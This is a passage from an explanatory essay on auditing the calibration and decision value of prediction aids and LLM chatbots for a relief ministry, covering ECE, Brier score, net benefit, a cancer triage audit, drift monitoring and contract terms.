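An official can use expected calibration error (ECE) to check whether to take the percentages at face value, but the uninformative aid A gets a perfect score. ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because it averages the absolute gaps between stated confidence and observed frequency, so chance gaps never cancel. If a perfectly calibrated aid has ten labels at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, its measured ECE will average about 0.10 instead of zero. With real data, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found an average ECE of 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500. Comparing two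 models takes even more labels. In one comparison in *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), it took about 750 labels to show which model had the lower ECE.

Plots of observed against predicted risk are no more stable. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies, of 100 patients each, for a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies.

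The auditor computes the Brier score by averaging the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes. For example, if five localities have stated probabilities of 10%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 80%, and only the last three need relief, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.01, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, and their average is 0.142. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and ranking. It is a proper scoring rule, and it avoids the small-sample bias of ECE because it doesn't group cases.

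Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, explain that the Brier score equals the cost of wrong decisions averaged over every possible action threshold from 0 to 1. The score suits a buyer who has no idea which thresholds users have, but it can mislead a buyer who has some idea. In the table, it ranks C above D although D saves the relief ministry 600. Flores and colleagues therefore derive a version that averages only over plausible thresholds. A ministry that estimates the loss at between 50 and 200 could average over thresholds from 10% to 40%.

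AUROC, which measures ranking ability, suits a government that can pay only a fixed number of places, as in Togo. The share of questions answered at a fixed error rate suits a chatbot whose users can tolerate, say, one wrong answer in twenty, provided the auditor sets the cut-off using separate labels. Sellers may offer none of these measures. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy, which counts a needless delivery and a missed emergency as equal errors, was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score.

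For a ministry that knows its costs, the most direct measure is the loss at its own threshold. The auditor adds 20 for each delivery the aid would recommend and 100 for each locality in need that it would miss. To interpret the total, the auditor compares it with the loss from sending relief everywhere (here 2,000) and from sending none (3,000). Aids A and C add nothing for this ministry, because following them means sending relief everywhere.

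Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit, which *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) contrasts with AUROC for this reason. Net benefit is the share of cases that are correct alarms, minus t/(1 − t) times the share that are false alarms, where t is the threshold. It is 0.24 − 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.20 for aid B and 0.30 − 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.125 for sending everywhere.

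Measures of a model's value for decisions can also need fewer labels. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* reports that precise estimates for the COVID-19 model require 949 patients for calibration slope (how fast true risk rises with predicted risk), 347 for ranking ability, and only 38 for net benefit at a 10% threshold. The last figure is probably so low because 43% of patients deteriorated, so a 10% threshold means acting on nearly everyone.

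### Similar calibration, different usefulness

Published results on language models show the same disagreement between measures. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores confidence by the decisions it leads to. It uses the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers, −t/(1 − t), and averages over all confidence thresholds t. A right answer given with confidence s then scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer scores −1.40 at 90% confidence and −3.62 at 99%. A model that always abstains scores 0.

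On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium each got about a fifth of the answers right. Their expected calibration errors were 0.68 and 0.69, and their ranking was nearly identical. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with almost complete certainty. An official who accepted only answers given with high confidence would have rejected more of Mistral's errors.

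Recalibration raised Llama's score to 0.02, which removes the harm but is barely better than the 0 a model would score by never answering. Llama's score also rose, from −2.97 to −0.25, when Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for three candidate answers with a probability for each, so an audit's results apply only to the prompt tested.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that a single error made with near certainty can dominate the score, which is a problem in small audits. In a test of 50 answers, the average differs by 0.14 depending on whether one answer given at 99.9% confidence is right or wrong. The score also counts very strict thresholds that a relief ministry doesn't have, so it suits a general chatbot better than a map used for one decision.

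Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human feedback. Calibration error, measured by agreement among repeated answers, fell from 0.365 to 0.325 with the further training. But AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.59 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A buyer who looked only at calibration would have picked the further-trained version.

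### Checks without labels

Matta and colleagues also use a set of measures, CoherenceBench, to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. For example, the chance that a district is short of food in both March and April can't exceed the chance for April alone. They compared two-step questions with the second step alone, where the model was given the answer to the first. The full question is at least as hard, so the model's repeated answers to it shouldn't agree with one another more than its answers to the second step do. In 31% of cases, they did. A low rate of such violations can also be a bad sign. When the same model stated its confidence directly, the rate was only 4.9%, because it gave nearly every answer close to 100%.

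Such checks are cheap because they need no survey. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance of drought at 30%, the chance of a food shortage at 60% with drought and 10% without, and the overall chance of a shortage at 40%. The first three figures imply an overall chance of 25%, so at least one of the four is wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models this way. Inconsistency varied about 4.5-fold between them, and models were more likely to be wrong on items where they were persistently inconsistent.

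Consistency checks can't replace local labels. Just as nobody can measure a model's accuracy in a new place from unlabelled data alone, no check that uses only the aid's outputs can show whether its confidence is right there. The same limit applies when a second chatbot grades the first without access to the true answers. Wang proves this limit for calibration but goes too far in concluding that self-evaluation carries zero information about it. The proof concerns the worst case, and the results on inconsistency suggest that these checks can usefully warn of miscalibration, though they can't rule it out.

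### An audit of cancer triage

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) shows how good coverage can hide the errors that matter. It studied models that predict whether lung cancer patients will die within two years. The models were developed on one group of patients and applied to another in which deaths were less common (28 of 123). A conformal rule turned each prediction into one of three actions: release the patient without review, flag the case as urgent, or defer to a doctor.

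The team randomly divided the 123 patients into three separate groups, and repeated this 200 times. Each time, they used 31 patients to correct the model for the lower death rate, 31 to set the conformal limits and 61 to evaluate the result.

For the model based on clinical data, the correction cut the share of patients needing review from 100% to 42.5%, while coverage hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the rule now released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Overall coverage did not reflect this because most patients survived. When 23% of cases have the outcome, coverage can be 90% overall but only 56% among those cases.

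Setting separate limits for patients who died and those who survived reduced the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but 95.6% of patients then needed review. The rule requires at least nine deaths among the patients used to set the limits, and a group of 31 contained only seven on average. The team would need about 55 patients in that group for a 90% chance of at least nine deaths, which would leave fewer for the evaluation.

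The evidence comes from one small set of past patients, and the repeated splits reuse the same people. A second model, based on scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, both with and without the correction. Still, a relief ministry could easily make the same mistake by checking only overall coverage. It should also count how many localities in need the decision aid clears, and what share of all cleared localities are in need. Among the released patients, 14.8% died. At the relief ministry's costs, the same rate of need would justify holding back relief. A hospital would judge the same figures very differently, because for it a missed death is far worse than an unnecessary review.

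### What goes wrong after launch

Once the decision aid is in use, officials often learn outcomes only where they acted. Relief teams report whether the places they visited needed help, but nobody reports from the places the aid judged safe to skip. The ministry's records then include every needless delivery but no missed emergencies, so staff may conclude that the aid is too cautious. The remedy is to keep visiting a random sample of the skipped localities every season. Outcomes can also be missing for other reasons. Li and colleagues excluded many of their original 211 patients because the patients' data were incomplete or their two-year survival was unknown.

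Relief can also prevent the harm the decision aid predicted. Suppose the decision aid correctly gives 100 localities a 60% chance of hunger, the ministry sends food to all of them, and a later survey finds hunger in only 10. The decision aid will look overconfident. If the vendor retrains it on those results, it will learn that such places are safe and may fail to flag them the next season. Interviewers should therefore measure need before the food arrives. If they can't, the auditor can check something that relief doesn't change, such as the harvest. When the budget covers only some of the localities with similar probabilities, choosing among them by lottery is fair and also provides an untreated group for comparison, but no ministry should withhold relief it can afford to test a model.

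An audit also goes out of date. Wang calculates its lifetime by dividing the tolerated error by the rate of drift. If the ministry can accept coverage 10 points below the claimed level and coverage falls by 2 points a month, the audit lasts five months. Nobody knows the rate of drift in advance, so the formula is more useful for thinking about the schedule than for forecasting. The models in the World Bank's poverty contest failed after COVID, and Riley and colleagues cite vaccines as a reason to revalidate a COVID-19 model. A ministry should likewise repeat its audit after a currency collapse, a war or a new subsidy, even if the next audit isn't due.

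Between shocks, collecting 20 new labels a season gives 80 over four seasons, about as many as the full test needs. The auditor should also check each season's 20 labels separately, because a sudden failure could go unnoticed in the pooled total.

Vendors also change their models, sometimes without changing the name. For a chatbot, the auditor can ask the old and new versions the same set of private questions and count only those that exactly one version got right. Suppose that out of 200 questions, the new version gets 20 wrong that the old one got right, and 8 right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 4% of the time. For a map, the auditor can compare both versions with existing labels, unless the vendor has since trained on those labels.

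### Whether officials decide better

An aid can pass its audit and still leave decisions unchanged, as when the admissions officers largely ignored their model's scores. Officials might still benefit from the ranking of an aid that fails because its percentages are wrong. Only a trial that compares decisions made with and without the aid can show whether it improves them.

The first stage can take place on paper. The audit has already measured need in 79 localities, so the ministry can check decisions about them without a new survey. It assigns officials at random to three groups. The first gets only the usual files, the second also gets the aid's best estimate, and the third gets the files and the aid's full message, with its range and threshold. Each official decides whether to send relief, hold back or order a survey in 20 of the localities, without seeing the audit's results. The score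 is the average cost of the decisions: 20 for sending relief, 100 for withholding it from a locality in need, and 10 for a survey, plus 20 if the survey finds need. The 20 localities should include some where the aid was wrong, to test whether officials notice.

If officials' average costs per locality have a standard deviation of 5, detecting a difference of 2 with 80% power takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 5²/2² = 98 officials in each group. A small ministry might have to compare only two groups or accept that it can detect only larger differences.

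Decisions on paper have no consequences, so a second stage should follow in the field. The ministry introduces the decision aid in district offices in random order and compares spending and unmet need between offices that have it and those still waiting. It should randomise whole offices rather than individual officials, because colleagues share information. Interviewers must measure need in the same way in both groups, including in places that got nothing. The precision of this stage depends much more on the number of offices than on the number of localities.

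### Who holds the test data, and what the contract requires

A national statistics office is usually the best choice to hold the test data, since it has lists of localities and trained interviewers. The vendor should not hold the data because it could train on them, and the team that bought the aid has its own reasons to want it to pass. Many statistics offices have lost funding, so the ministry should include the cost of the audit in the budget for the aid. In a survey for GIZ's *Data & AI for Policy Innovation* (2026), almost all respondents from the German federal government's data labs named a lack of in-house data and AI skills as a problem. A statistics office with a much smaller budget may also lack these skills and need a university to run the analysis.

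The failures described above suggest what to put in the contract:

- The vendor names the exact version and prompt, gives notice of any change, and keeps the old version running until the new one has passed.
- The vendor supplies predictions for every place on the ministry's list before fieldwork, including those it would normally withhold.
- The ministry keeps a log of every output, with its confidence, language, version and any refusal.
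- The vendor lists its training labels by district and year, for the support record.
- The vendor may not store or train on audit questions. (The auditor should still replace some each year, since every test sends them to the vendor's system.)
- The ministry may publish results by region and language, and may suspend use and payment if the aid reaches the agreed stopping result.

After each audit, the statistics office can give the vendor the old labels to improve the aid, then draw a fresh sample for the next test. The ministry also needs a fallback that works without the vendor, such as the protective default or last season's list, because officials will keep using a failed aid if they have no alternative.
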